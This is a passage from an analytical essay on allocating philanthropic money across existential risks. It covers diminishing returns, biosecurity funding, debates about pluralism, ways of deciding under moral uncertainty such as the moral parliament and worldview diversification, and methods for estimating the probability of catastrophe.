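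*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy tries to equalize marginal returns, meaning the good done by the last dollar spent in each area. If the last dollar spent on AI risk does more good than the last dollar spent on nuclear war, the funder should move money from nuclear war to AI until the two are equal. With logarithmic returns and equal tractability, they are equal when spending on each risk is proportional to its size. The table shows the resulting shares. Its last column assumes instead that AI risk is a hundred times harder to reduce than the others.

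| Risk | Ord's estimate | Points removed by one unit of effort | Best share of spending | Best share if AI is 100 times harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 10% | 0.1 | 74% | 3% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.033 | 25% | 92% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.001 | 1% | 3% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.001 | 1% | 3% |

Rounding makes the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

With diminishing returns, the best allocation is therefore a very uneven split rather than full concentration on one risk. An equal split is also less wasteful than under constant returns, where a funder who divided the money equally would need three times the budget to remove as much risk as one who put everything into AI. On this model, the equal split would need about 2.1 times the budget to remove as much risk as the proportional split.

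The 1% shares are the least reliable part of the result. A logarithmic curve makes the first dollar spent on any risk infinitely valuable, so the model always allocates some money to every risk. The shares therefore don't prove that a small risk deserves a small budget.

The shares also apply to everyone's combined spending, so a single donor has to look at what others are already funding. In an invented example, the world spends $900 million on AI, $50 million on engineered pandemics and $25 million each on nuclear war and climate change. AI then receives 90% of the total, well above 74%. The next dollar does six times as much good on pandemics as on AI, so even a donor who agreed completely with Ord's ranking would give to pandemic work.

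Tractability matters just as much. If reducing AI risk is a little over three times as hard as reducing pandemic risk, the first dollars should go to pandemics. At a hundredfold difference, AI ranks level with nuclear war, and beyond that it ranks below. Such a difference can undercut the case for concentrating on AI without favoring an even spread. In the last column of the table, it moves most of the money from AI to pandemics, which then receive 92%.

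Oehlsen treats importance, neglectedness and tractability as stand-ins for expected cost-effectiveness where estimating it directly would be too difficult or error-prone, rather than as separate goals. Errors in Ord's estimates would also shift the shares.

### What the probability of catastrophe leaves out

Bostrom's rule and the arithmetic above both measure success by how much an action lowers the probability of catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research organization Forethought, challenges that measure from within longtermism. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) divides the value of an action into two parts:

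overall impact = (change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe) × (value of a future without catastrophe) + (new chance of avoiding catastrophe) × (change in the value of that future)

Under Maxipok, only the chance of avoiding catastrophe matters. The paper imagines a time when small terrorist groups can build weapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less moral diversity, making the future 5% worse at every later time. If a future without catastrophe is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it, but Maxipok still recommends the world government because it removes the risk of extinction.

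The rule would be safe if nearly all possible futures were either very good or almost worthless, because then little could matter except the odds between the two. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall into two such groups. He has suggested that sufficiently good civilizations might approach the best possible path over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a permanent dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid learning it, so the future could turn out anywhere between terrible and excellent.

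If the paper is right, longtermists should add to their priorities. They might try to delay irreversible decisions, for example through a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, or to keep any single country or company from dominating the institutions that govern advanced AI. Reducing existential risk is still important on the paper's account. The paper also compares options by expected value, as Bostrom does, so it offers little support for spreading money across causes without ranking them. But it shows that a ranking by probability of catastrophe can leave out some of the best options.

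### A separate budget for the worst pandemics

Funders can also concentrate on the largest risks within a subject. A government that funds "biosecurity" will mostly prepare for the kinds of outbreak its agencies have seen before. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, finds that most government spending on health security doesn't target the most extreme pandemics. According to 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, existing biodefense and public health work often overlooks disasters of this size and largely neglects the mechanisms most likely to cause them. One remedy is to treat the worst biological events as a separate category with its own funding.

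Open Philanthropy followed this approach in January 2017, when it recommended $16 million over three years for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a think tank. The grant was the foundation's largest in biosecurity to that date. Open Philanthropy (2017) said that part of the money was for an initiative on global catastrophic risks from pandemic pathogens, and that to its knowledge there had been "little to no recent work" on such risks within biosecurity.

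In July 2017, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published a working definition of global catastrophic biological risks. It covers sudden, widespread disasters that governments and the private sector could not control even together. The center argued in *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition of Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2017) that a shared definition could help focus collective efforts and send resources where they were needed.

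Jaime Yassif, the program officer who ran Open Philanthropy's biosecurity work, welcomed the discussion in her commentary *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* (2017). She focused on pandemics that could kill more than 100 million people and on less familiar threats, such as an organism that damaged fertility worldwide. She expected a pandemic on that scale to cause failures in other systems, which would make it worse, and thought engineered pathogens might pose more of this risk than natural ones.

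Ordinary preparation may not be enough for a disaster that meets Yassif's threshold. *For the Good of the Globe*, a paper on what states owe each other in preventing such disasters, puts worldwide excess deaths during Covid in 2020–2021 at around fifteen million, about a seventh of that threshold. A health service that is ready for another Covid could fail completely in a pandemic seven times as deadly, particularly if power, transport and food supplies also failed.

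The economic argument for the category resembles Bostrom's. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) addressed the objection that extinction from a biological weapon is too unlikely to be worth the money. They roughly estimated the risk and compared the cost-effectiveness of reducing it with that of existing biosecurity work. They found that reducing extinction risk can be more cost-effective than reducing smaller risks, even on conservative estimates. Their result depends on counting the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing.

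Neglect strengthens the argument, and even people sympathetic to the cause had neglected biosecurity. Zabel (2017), then at Open Philanthropy, told an effective altruist audience that its members had known about biosecurity for some time but hadn't looked into it as deeply as AI, farm animal welfare or global poverty.

A separate budget for catastrophic biological risks can still fund measures that would help in ordinary outbreaks, such as the diagnostic tools and broad-spectrum antivirals that Yassif recommended. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) distinguishes biosecurity from typical global health work because biosecurity deals with relatively unlikely but very bad outcomes. But it groups natural pandemics, bioterrorism and laboratory accidents together, since better public health preparation would help against all of them. Founders Pledge likewise asks donors to support measures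 that work against any pathogen and hold up in the worst case. Funders can therefore concentrate money on the most severe outcomes and still address different causes with different methods.

Its boundary is still not fixed. Six years after the commentary, *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) defined these risks as events that could severely damage human civilization and might jeopardize its long-term survival. A fast-moving pandemic that overwhelmed every government but left civilization largely intact would fit the center's definition but not necessarily the 2023 one. The boundary determines which projects can draw on the dedicated money.

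The episode also illustrates the pluralists' complaint about concentrated funding. One foundation paid for part of the center's work on these risks, and its program officer then commented on the result. Yassif's official biography, in the records of the U.S. Congress (2021), credits her with about $40 million in biosecurity grants that "rebuilt the field". A defender of concentration would answer that almost nobody was working on the worst cases until a funder decided they came first. Both descriptions fit the facts. Another funder with different views could have provided a check without abolishing the category.

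### Objections to the 2023 statement

People who favor concentration often object to the way pluralists argue as well as to their conclusions. Several did so in the comments on the forum copy of the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, where Futerman replied at length.

John Halstead, a researcher who has written on climate risk, objected that the statement gives no criterion for which kinds of diversity to admit. The signatories write that "differences are a strength". Halstead said that, taken literally, this would mean recruiting more homophobes, Trump supporters and people who want China to invade Taiwan, which he was sure the signatories didn't want. But if they believe only that some differences help and others do harm, everyone already agrees with them, and the statement has no substance until they specify which differences help.

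Futerman accepted that "the tent has to stop somewhere" and said he didn't want racists or homophobes in the field. He thought Halstead had, if anything, understated the difficulty of setting limits, which includes deciding whether to admit people who expect God to bring about the apocalypse and what to do when two methods disagree. But he saw no reason to abandon pluralism because of that difficulty, and preferred to let a broader community work out its boundaries over time. Another commenter supported him, arguing that people can often tell that a community needs more of something before they know how much more.

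That answer is good for someone deciding which way the field should move, but less useful to a grantmaker who can fund only ten of forty proposals and needs a reason to choose one neglected approach over another. Futerman offered candidates, including a theory of existential risk based on Edmund Burke's conservative thought, but his list reflected his own interests rather than a rule the signatories had agreed on.

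Leaving the boundaries open may also favor whoever argues loudest. A commenter familiar with CSER's internal discussions wrote that the center has an activist strand of the kind Halstead disliked, but that its staff regularly reject this as a majority position. Some unorthodox groups are better at promoting themselves and crowd out quieter ones. Futerman agreed that this was a tension and hoped that spreading funding power more widely would ease it.

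A commenter also objected, correctly, that the more qualities a funder tries to maximize at once, the less well it can do on each. Suppose a funder scores applicants on several unrelated, normally distributed qualities, gives each equal weight and picks the highest totals. With two qualities, the winners exceed the average on each by about 71% as much as they would if the funder had chosen on that quality alone. With four, the figure is 50%.

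Whether that is a loss depends on how much the added qualities matter. The same winners are better overall, because their advantages across four qualities add up to twice the advantage that a search for one quality would produce. The objection is strong only against criteria that contribute nothing to the work.

Futerman thought existing evaluation methods failed to identify what the field needed, and he would give more weight to novelty. He also argued that geographic breadth can be cheap. His example was the DEGREES initiative, which supports geoengineering research in developing countries with money from Open Philanthropy. He believed it had built the world's largest geoengineering research team for less than the budget of one fellowship program in Cambridge.

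The commenter accepted the point about cost but expected applicants from richer countries to contribute sooner on average, because they had more training. The two were closer on ideas than on demographics. The commenter thought science would advance faster if funders took more chances on unorthodox proposals, because the possible gains from most research projects are much larger than the possible losses. The objection is therefore stronger against some ways of choosing people than against pluralism of method.

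A foundation that ranks risks by expected loss alone will put those with the largest expected loss at the top. If it also scores them on how soon they would occur, how unfairly their harms would be distributed and how much public concern they cause, its top choices will usually have a smaller expected loss. Anyone who thinks expected loss already includes everything important will conclude that the extra criteria only make the ranking worse.

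Halstead's broader complaint was that pluralism would make a distinctive community ordinary. He roughly estimated that effective altruism makes up less than 1% of the social movements trying to do good, and thought nearly all the rest work on causes that sound good and lean left. He had seen many proposals to make effective altruism more like them in the name of diversity, which he considered an "Orwellian" use of the word. A community with a distinctive view adds more variety to the world by keeping that view than by adopting everyone else's.

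This argument depends on the difference between variety within communities and variety among them. If ten research centers, each with its own method, all adopted an equal mixture of the ten methods, each center would become more diverse, but the centers would all have the same mixture. Some methods might also lose the concentrated group of experts needed to develop them.

Futerman replied that Halstead was attacking a different proposal. The statement concerns existential risk studies, a wider academic field in which effective altruists would take part and keep their own approach. They would not have to join Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest movement that Halstead had linked to the pluralists. The variety of signatories supports Futerman, since they include people from the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, both close to effective altruism.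 Halstead's percentages were also impressions, not measurements. His worry would be stronger if pluralist hiring and funding consistently brought in people who already agreed with one another, but we can't tell from a statement of intent whether they will.

### Specialization among worldviews

Cremer and Kemp consider it a serious fault that people who study existential risk hold ethical views so unlike those of humanity as a whole. One reply to their paper argues that an unrepresentative field could be part of a division of labor that benefits everyone. If several ethical views are credible, each will usually do best, by its own standards, when it has extra influence over the parts of the world it cares about most. Total utilitarians who put the far future first care about existential risk research far more than most people do, and other views dominate the many fields where these utilitarians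 are almost absent.

In an invented example, longtermists and people focused on the present share influence over risk research and public health. The longtermists place 90% of their concern on risk research and 10% on public health. The others place 20% on risk research and 80% on public health. If each group has half the influence in both fields, each gets half of what it wants. If the longtermists lead risk research and the others lead public health, the longtermists get 90% of what they want and the others get 80%.

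The argument doesn't depend on which ethical view is true, so it is useful in a dispute where nobody expects to settle that question. It also doesn't justify total control. Its author claimed only that each view should concentrate its influence to some degree, and left open how far. On this argument, the field's mismatch with the public is not a fault in itself, so critics have to explain what harm it does.

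The main answer is that policies from this field affect everyone. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom suggests that some future dangers might require every state to monitor and regulate each significant group or individual within its territory. People who care little about the distant future would care a great deal about living under such monitoring. In the example above, suppose they now place 60% of their concern on risk research because of the policies it may lead to. They still get 50% of what they want if influence is shared equally, but only 40% if the longtermists lead the field, so the bargain no longer benefits both sides.

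Defenders of specialization can reply that longtermists can dominate a small research field without controlling policy. Legislation in a democracy passes through parties, agencies, courts and interest groups, so longtermists will meet plenty of opposition before anyone adopts a surveillance scheme. Defenders can add that future people, who have the most at stake in the longtermists' view, have no vote in those institutions.

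The first reply works well for laws that need a public majority. It works less well when a company or foundation can act on the advice without asking anyone, or when a government must respond to an emergency with whatever plans experts have already prepared. Bostrom warned of a related danger, that people could use speculative talk of catastrophe to justify oppressive security agencies and restrictions on civil liberties. Specialization is therefore easiest to defend for the choice of research questions, where mistakes mostly waste the field's own time. It becomes harder to defend the closer a proposal comes to governing people who had no part in it.

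## Middle positions: several worldviews, explicit priorities

A funder who finds several ethical outlooks credible needs a rule for turning them into one budget. On the specialization argument, each outlook would take priority in the areas its supporters care about most, but that doesn't help when they all want the same money. Philosophers and grantmakers have proposed other rules. Most start with a list of worldviews, bundles of ethical and empirical assumptions that imply a set of priorities. The funder then gives each worldview a credence, the probability that it is right.

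### Expected choiceworthiness

One rule treats uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about the weather. The funder lists the credible moral theories, gives each a credence, and scores every option under each theory by how strongly the theory favors it. Philosophers call this score the option's choiceworthiness. The funder then multiplies each score by the credence in the theory, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total:

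expected choiceworthiness of an option = sum over all theories of (credence in the theory) × (choiceworthiness of the option under that theory)

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend this rule at book length in *Moral Uncertainty*. It avoids a problem with following the most credible theory, which Newberry and Ord (2021) illustrate in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Suppose someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism, split equally among ten versions, and 10% in egoism. Each version gets 9%, so following the most credible theory would make this person an egoist. Expected choiceworthiness counts the ten versions together and also considers how much is at stake under each theory.

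But this attention to stakes means that a theory with very little credence can determine the entire result if enough is at stake under it. Newberry and Ord call this problem fanaticism. Their example is a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person.

Total utilitarianism can dominate debates about existential risk in the same way. Bostrom puts the number of future lives at 10^16 if humanity stays on Earth, which is more than a million times the number of people alive today. Cremer and Kemp cite estimates as high as 10^58 simulated lives if our descendants settle space. The stakes can be a million times higher under a theory that counts all those lives equally than under one that counts only the living, and giving the first theory a credence of 10% reduces that difference only tenfold.

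Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave an even larger ratio in a 2018 update on how the organization divides its money. He thought there was a chance, "easily over 10%", that he would one day value preventing extinction at least a trillion times more than a simple count of lives saved today would imply. Even weighted by a 10% probability, that multiple is a hundred billion. He expected that judging all grants on one scale would put practically the whole budget behind the longtermist view.

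This result depends on how the funder compares scores between theories, and philosophers have no agreed method for that. Karnofsky uses chickens to show how the same beliefs can lead to opposite recommendations. On one view, improving a chicken's life is worth at least a hundredth of improving a human's, and on another it is worth nothing. If the funder uses a human life as the unit, the first view can dominate, because a dollar helps so many more chickens than people. If the unit is a chicken's life, a human life is worth at most 100 on the first view and an astronomical number on the second, so the second view dominates even at 10% credence. Total utilitarianism likewise dominates only if the funder assumes that saving a life today is worth about the same under every theory.

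### The moral parliament

The moral parliament avoids comparing scores between theories. When Bostrom (2009) sketched the idea, which he was developing with Ord, he called it a kind of metaphor and "a bit under-determined". Newberry and Ord later proposed a more specific procedure:

1. Give each theory delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to its credence. A theory with 60% credence gets 60 of 100 seats.
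2. Put a decision and a list of options before the delegates.
3. Let them bargain. They can trade votes on one decision for votes on another, or propose a compromise that nobody had listed.
4. Have each delegate vote for one option, in the belief that a lottery will pick the winner and that each option's chance will equal its share of the vote.
5. Choose the option with the most votes.

Misleading the delegates in step 4 is harmless because they are imaginary. If they expected a majority vote, a theory with 51 of the 100 seats could ignore all the others. If they expect a lottery, ten delegates have a 10% chance of getting exactly what they want, so the majority has a reason to offer them something. A theory can't gain seats by claiming that more is at stake, though its delegates can concentrate their influence on the decisions they care about most.

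The parliament may not produce a ranking, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to rank risks. Suppose three theories each have a third of the seats. Delegates for the first put AI first, then pandemics, then nuclear war. Delegates for the second put pandemics first, then nuclear war, then AI. Delegates for the third put nuclear war first, then AI, then pandemics. Two thirds of the parliament then rank AI above pandemics, two thirds rank pandemics above nuclear war, and two thirds rank nuclear war above AI.

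Newberry and Ord consider this inconsistency a major theoretical defect, but also think it is almost inevitable for any method that avoids fanaticism. They cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who showed that every way of handling uncertainty is too reckless, too timid or inconsistent across choices. The inconsistency shrinks as the parliament settles more decisions together, because delegates can then give way on one to win another. But a single vote on everything would be too complicated. An annual budget is a reasonable compromise, and delegates can divide a budget even when they can't agree on a ranking.

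### One budget, three worldviews

In an invented example, a foundation has 100 units of money and finds three worldviews credible. It gives 60% credence to a near-term view, which counts people alive now and their children. It gives 30% to an ecological view, which puts living ecosystems first, and 10% to a longtermist view, which counts all future generations equally. Supporters of each view score four projects by the good that one unit of money would do, giving ten to their favorite. (Whether real worldviews order the risks this differently is a separate question.)

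| Project | Near-term view (60%) | Ecological view (30%) | Longtermist view (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outbreak response | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Climate adaptation | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| AI safety | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Defenses against any pathogen | 9 | 2 | 7 |

To use expected choiceworthiness, the foundation needs an exchange rate between the columns. Suppose it counts each longtermist point as a million of the others, in line with the population figures above. AI safety then scores about 1,000,001 per unit, the pathogen defenses about 700,006, and the other two projects less than 7 each. The foundation therefore gives all 100 units to AI safety, the project that near-term supporters like least. Credence in the longtermist view would have to fall to about two in a million before AI safety stopped ranking first. AI safety ranks first at any exchange rate above 16, so the exact rate hardly matters.

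Diminishing returns would spread this money over more projects without helping the other views. With logarithmic returns, about 59 units would go to AI safety and 41 to pathogen defenses, the only two projects that longtermists value.

If the foundation gives points in all three columns equal weight, pathogen defenses score 6.7 and outbreak response scores 6.6. With constant returns, the whole budget then goes to pathogen defenses.

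Under proportional shares, each view's supporters control money in proportion to the view's credence and spend it on their favorite project, so outbreak response gets 60 units, climate adaptation 30 and AI safety 10.

Supporters of the near-term and longtermist views can then improve on this result by trading. If near-term supporters move their 60 units from outbreak response to pathogen defenses, they lose 60 points by their own scoring and longtermists gain 420. In return, longtermists move their 10 units from AI safety to the same defenses, losing 30 points and giving near-term supporters 80. Overall, near-term supporters gain 20 points and longtermists gain 390, while ecological supporters are no worse off.

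| Procedure | Allocation | Near-term score | Ecological score | Longtermist score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, one longtermist point = a million others | AI safety 100 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, all points equal | Pathogen defenses 100 | 900 | 200 | 700 |
| Proportional shares | Outbreak response 60, climate adaptation 30, AI safety 10 | 700 | 440 | 100 |
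| Proportional shares with trade | Pathogen defenses 70, climate adaptation 30 | 720 | 440 | 490 |

After the trade, AI safety gets no money, yet longtermists do almost five times as well by their own standard as before. The groups could agree to the trade without converting scores from one column to another. The near-term and longtermist groups would both do even better if all the money went to pathogen defenses, but ecological supporters would then lose more than half of their score, a loss that proportional shares prevent.

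### Worldview diversification

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky described a looser version of this approach that Open Philanthropy was already using, which was to put substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible. He thought this made sense provided the funder is very unsure which worldview is best and would see strongly diminishing returns from putting everything behind one. His rough guess was that in a field such as AI risk, beyond some tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times the money would achieve only about twice as much.

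With that guess, spreading money can do more good even if one worldview looks better than the rest. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and an equal share of the budget does 5 units of good under the best and 1 unit under each of the others. An equal split achieves 14 units. Giving the whole budget to the best worldview achieves only 10, because ten times an equal share only doubles the good done. If the same curve holds throughout, giving the best worldview ten times as much as each of the others, a little over half the budget, achieves almost 16 units.

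The argument weakens as the gap between worldviews grows. On the same guess, putting everything into the best worldview beats an equal split once that worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepted that diminishing returns probably can't justify spreading money if one worldview offers opportunities orders of magnitude better than the rest. Many longtermists claim that one does. But he considered the plausible worldviews roughly similar in expected value, once he allowed for doubts about his whole method of estimating it.

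Karnofsky's second argument doesn't need a common scale. Before knowing who will be rich, people with different values might agree that whoever ends up with far more money will spend some of it on each person's most important cause. With ten people and Karnofsky's guess about returns, the rich person would achieve about half as much by their own standards as by spending everything on their own cause. The others would be far better off, and any of them might have been the rich one. This argument works best for a foundation that is much larger than other funders in its fields. Karnofsky didn't think someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year should diversify in this way.

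By 2018 he had a tentative procedure in which Open Philanthropy would divide its capital into "buckets", each with its own worldview and its own standard for judging grants. The size of each bucket would depend partly on how credible its worldview seemed. Agreements between buckets could also direct more capital to a worldview when it had exceptional opportunities by its own standards. The foundation would add money for practical purposes, such as keeping expertise in science and policy, and would keep revising the bucket sizes over the years.

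Karnofsky's example of an exceptional opportunity, again comparing people and animals, is a hypothetical treatment for a rare disease that could improve two million years of human life for $1 million. That would be about a thousand times as cost-effective as the best options usually available for helping people, but on one set of assumptions less than half as cost-effective as campaigns to help caged hens. Ranking both on a single scale would therefore mean giving all the money to the campaigns. Karnofsky found it intuitively right to fund the treatment anyway, because it would do an unusual amount of good on one view while giving up a fairly ordinary amount on the other.

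This procedure divides money among buckets, but within each bucket it funds whatever does the most good by that worldview's standards. It therefore spreads money across existential risks only if the worldviews favor different risks. Staff running a longtermist bucket would still compare AI with pandemics by how much each grant improves humanity's long-term prospects. A pluralist who wanted more money for nuclear arms control or preventing soil erosion might find that the foundation had diversified into farm animal welfare instead.

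### Cluster thinking

Cluster thinking limits the influence of an extreme number without assigning money to worldviews. Karnofsky explained it in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), a post on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In sequence thinking, a person builds a single model, fills in a best guess for each step and accepts the conclusion. In cluster thinking, the person considers what several perspectives recommend and weighs each recommendation by how robust the perspective is. A robust perspective would probably survive more information and better reasoning.

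His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonization more likely. In a sequence calculation, he discounts the space charity's estimated benefit by 95%, then by 75%, 80% and another 95%, to account for various kinds of doubt. Together these reduce the estimate 8,000-fold, but the space charity still wins because the assumed number of future lives is so large. A cluster thinker counts the same calculation as one weak point in favor of the space charity, and chooses the vaccination charity because it has a more reliable cost estimate, a better-run organization, more support from experts and a class of similar charities with a better record.

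Under what Karnofsky calls "sandboxing", a poorly supported claim that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than a poorly supported claim that it is 10 times as promising. An argument has to become less uncertain before it changes a cluster thinker's mind, even if they can find no flaw in it.

A crude version of sandboxing, in which the foundation caps the exchange rate for longtermist points, can change the result in the three-worldview example. Pathogen defenses win if the cap is 10, but AI safety wins if it is 20. The method doesn't determine which cap is right, so a cluster thinker has replaced one hard judgment with another. But the new judgment is about how far to trust an argument, which people can investigate by testing the argument's assumptions.

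Karnofsky also believed that sequence thinking was better for discussion and for finding new ideas, because it makes assumptions visible and allows surprising conclusions. He preferred cluster thinking for choosing what to do. On his account, a researcher may follow a single model to its conclusions, but the person who allocates the money should consult several. A foundation that funds many kinds of research and then follows one ranking does nearly the opposite.

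The approach can be too cautious about unfamiliar dangers. Cluster thinkers often demand stronger support for stranger conclusions and give a lot of weight to conventional opinion. This protects a funder from mistakes based on elaborate arguments, but it would also have held back money from research on engineered pandemics or advanced AI while most experts thought such dangers far-fetched.

### Agreement on the action alone

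The trade in the example above contains an incompletely theorized agreement, an idea Stix and Maas took from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Near-term supporters back the pathogen defenses to protect people alive now, longtermists back them to prevent extinction, and neither group has to persuade the other.

Without the pathogen defenses, the two groups would have no action to agree on. They could still divide the money into proportional shares, because that doesn't require them to agree on how to use it.

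Some conflicts can't be settled by dividing money either. Suppose supporters of one view want a worldwide halt to a dangerous line of research, while supporters of another think the halt would itself deprive humanity of its future. Stopping half of the laboratories would satisfy neither group. If each group spends its share of a budget lobbying against the other, much of the spending cancels out. Both would gain by agreeing to spend the money on something else, but that wouldn't settle whether to halt the research. A moral parliament can decide such cases by voting, though one side will lose.

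### Places at the table and the guest list

None of these procedures determines which worldviews or research methods belong on the list. Halstead objected to the 2023 statement on the grounds that pluralists never say whom they would leave out. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang, a leading defender of pluralism in science, imagined a critic raising the same worry by asking, if scientists cultivate a hundred flowers, "how do you keep the weeds out?" He answered that pluralism is about "how many places we should have at the table" and can't be expected to settle the separate question of who should fill them.

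Chang's answer shows that pluralism doesn't make a logical mistake, but a pluralist with room for only a limited number of ideas still has to choose among them. Duerr and Fischer (2025), who quote his reply in *Rationally warranted promise*, propose a way to choose. They ask whether an idea is worth pursuing, meaning worth developing and testing. This is different from asking whether it is true, because a scientist can reasonably work on a theory without believing it.

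On Duerr and Fischer's account, an idea is worth pursuing if its likely benefits are high compared with the mental effort of developing it and the promise of the alternatives that scientists neglect meanwhile. The benefits are the qualities of a good theory that it may turn out to have, such as fit with the evidence, explanatory power and coherence. An evaluator ranks these qualities and checks the ranking against scientific achievements they admire and against their wider view of science, adjusting all three until they fit together. Duerr and Fischer suggest that evaluators then either accept every idea above a threshold or rank the ideas and start from the top. Futerman's proposed lottery uses a threshold, since only research proposals above a certain bar enter it.

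This lets pluralists reply to Halstead that they can welcome many methods and still reject those with too little promise. Duerr and Fischer also think their test could favor ideas outside the mainstream, and they cite the physicist John Bell's argument for pursuing alternatives to standard quantum mechanics.

The test would be harder to apply in existential risk studies than in physics. Duerr and Fischer expect most evaluators to agree roughly on which past achievements are exemplary, such as relativity or the modern theory of evolution. Existential risk researchers have few such successes for comparison, so their thresholds might differ widely. Under the test, an idea also counts as easier to pursue if it connects well with established science. Other qualities can outweigh this advantage, but it favors methodical searches close to existing ideas, which Currie thought were already too common.

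The proposal applies more to inquiry than to setting priorities. Duerr and Fischer leave material costs and practical benefits for future work, so an elegant theory about a minor hazard could rank ahead of a clumsy theory about a lethal one. A funder could combine the two approaches by using the threshold to decide which research is good enough, then dividing the money among that research according to the size of the risks.

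### Arbitrary shares and the power to set them

People who favor concentration object that the shares are arbitrary. Karnofsky himself called an equal split between two worldviews "blunt and unprincipled", though useful as a starting point. Under an equal split, one longtermist and one near-term bucket each get half the money. If the funder divides the near-term bucket into one for people and one that includes animals, the longtermist share falls to a third, even though nobody has changed their mind about the future. Making shares proportional to credence solves this problem, because dividing a worldview in two also divides its credence, but the credences are still guesses.

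They also object that dividing the money wastes it. In the example, proportional shares without trade achieve only a tenth of what the longtermists could have achieved with the whole budget. A pluralist can reply that putting everything into AI safety achieves only a tenth of what the near-term supporters could have achieved. Longtermists will answer that their loss is far larger because it includes future generations, but comparing the two losses again requires an exchange rate between the worldviews.

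The dispute depends on whether such a rate exists. If it does and is anywhere near a million, proportional shares are very hard to defend as a way to do the most good. If it doesn't, nobody can add losses under one worldview to losses under another, and the charge of waste applies only within each worldview. Trade is valuable in both cases, since it makes some groups better off by their own standards without harming the others.

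Pluralists complain instead that these procedures leave power with whoever sets the weights. Open Philanthropy planned to have interested staff enter their own figures for the key questions, discuss their differences and record the median answers. The funders would then make the final decision. A moral parliament is even less like a real parliament. Its seats reflect the beliefs of a single decision-maker, so a view that a billion people hold gets no delegates if the funder gives it no credence.

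*Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* distinguishes each person's uncertainty about morality from disagreement between people about it. Philosophers have studied the two largely separately. The moral parliament and expected choiceworthiness address the uncertainty, so a funder who uses them carefully may still impose a decision on people who would have given moral theories quite different weights.

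The choice of rule also affects who has influence over the budget. With proportional shares, moving ten percentage points of credence from one view to another moves ten units of the budget. With expected choiceworthiness and an exchange rate of a million, raising the longtermist credence from 10% to 60% changes nothing because AI safety already gets the whole budget, so whoever picks the exchange rate has far more influence than whoever picks the credences. Whoever lists the options has power too, since the trade in the example was possible only because someone had included defenses against any pathogen. A foundation that publishes its weights, exchange rates and options gives outsiders specific choices to criticize, though it can still ignore the criticism.

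## Can the risks be ranked when their probabilities are so uncertain?

The last two sections set budgets as if the probability of each catastrophe were known. Many pluralists doubt that anyone knows those probabilities well enough to base budgets on them. People who favor concentration can accept much of this doubt, because if one risk is estimated to be a hundred times as probable as another, their order may still be right even when both estimates are far off. The reliability of a ranking depends on how large the errors are compared with the gaps between the estimates.

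Some critics think policy should not rely on these probability estimates at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues this for AI. The essay acknowledges that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late to be useful, but argues that governments have to prioritize and already give little attention to some possible risks, such as alien invasion.

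### Ten ways to estimate a risk

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. Although SJ Beard later signed the 2023 statement on pluralism, the three researchers think setting priorities requires numbers. Some futurists map several possible futures without saying how likely each one is. Beard, Rowe and Fox reply that people who want to reduce existential risk also have to choose between research projects and trade one risk against another, and need probabilities to do both.

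They sorted the methods into ten kinds and informally rated each on four criteria: how well it uses the limited evidence (rigor), how well it handles what nobody knows (uncertainty), how much its results help with policy and communication (utility), and how easily a small research group can use it (accessibility).

| Method | Rigor | Uncertainty | Utility | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments | very low | very low | very low | high |
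| Extrapolation and toy models | low | low | low | high |
| Fault trees | medium | low | medium | medium |
| Bayesian networks | high/medium | high | medium | low |
| Adapted large-scale models | high | high | high | very low |
| One person's opinion | low/medium | very low | low | high |
| Opinion surveys | medium | low | low | medium |
| Weighted averages of opinion | low/medium | low | low | low |
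| Structured expert discussion | high/medium | medium | medium | low |
| Prediction markets | medium | low | low | medium |

The best-known philosophical argument is the doomsday argument. A person picked at random from everyone who will ever live is unlikely to be among the first 5%. If we are like that person, at least 5% of all humans have probably been born already, which limits how many are still to come. Estimates from different versions of the argument range from a chance below 2.5% that humanity will die out within 5,100 years to a 20% chance that it will die out within the next century. Beard and colleagues would use such arguments only to set a prior, the probability someone starts from before looking at the evidence. Priors matter more than usual here because there is so little evidence to correct them.

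A toy model combines a few simple assumptions about how a disaster happens with numbers from past events. One model estimates the chance that laboratory work on influenza will start a pandemic by multiplying the chance of an infection in the laboratory by the chance that biosecurity then fails. Two groups of scientists applied this model to the same risk and got estimates that differed by a factor of more than ten million. By comparison, Ord's estimate for AI is only a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war.

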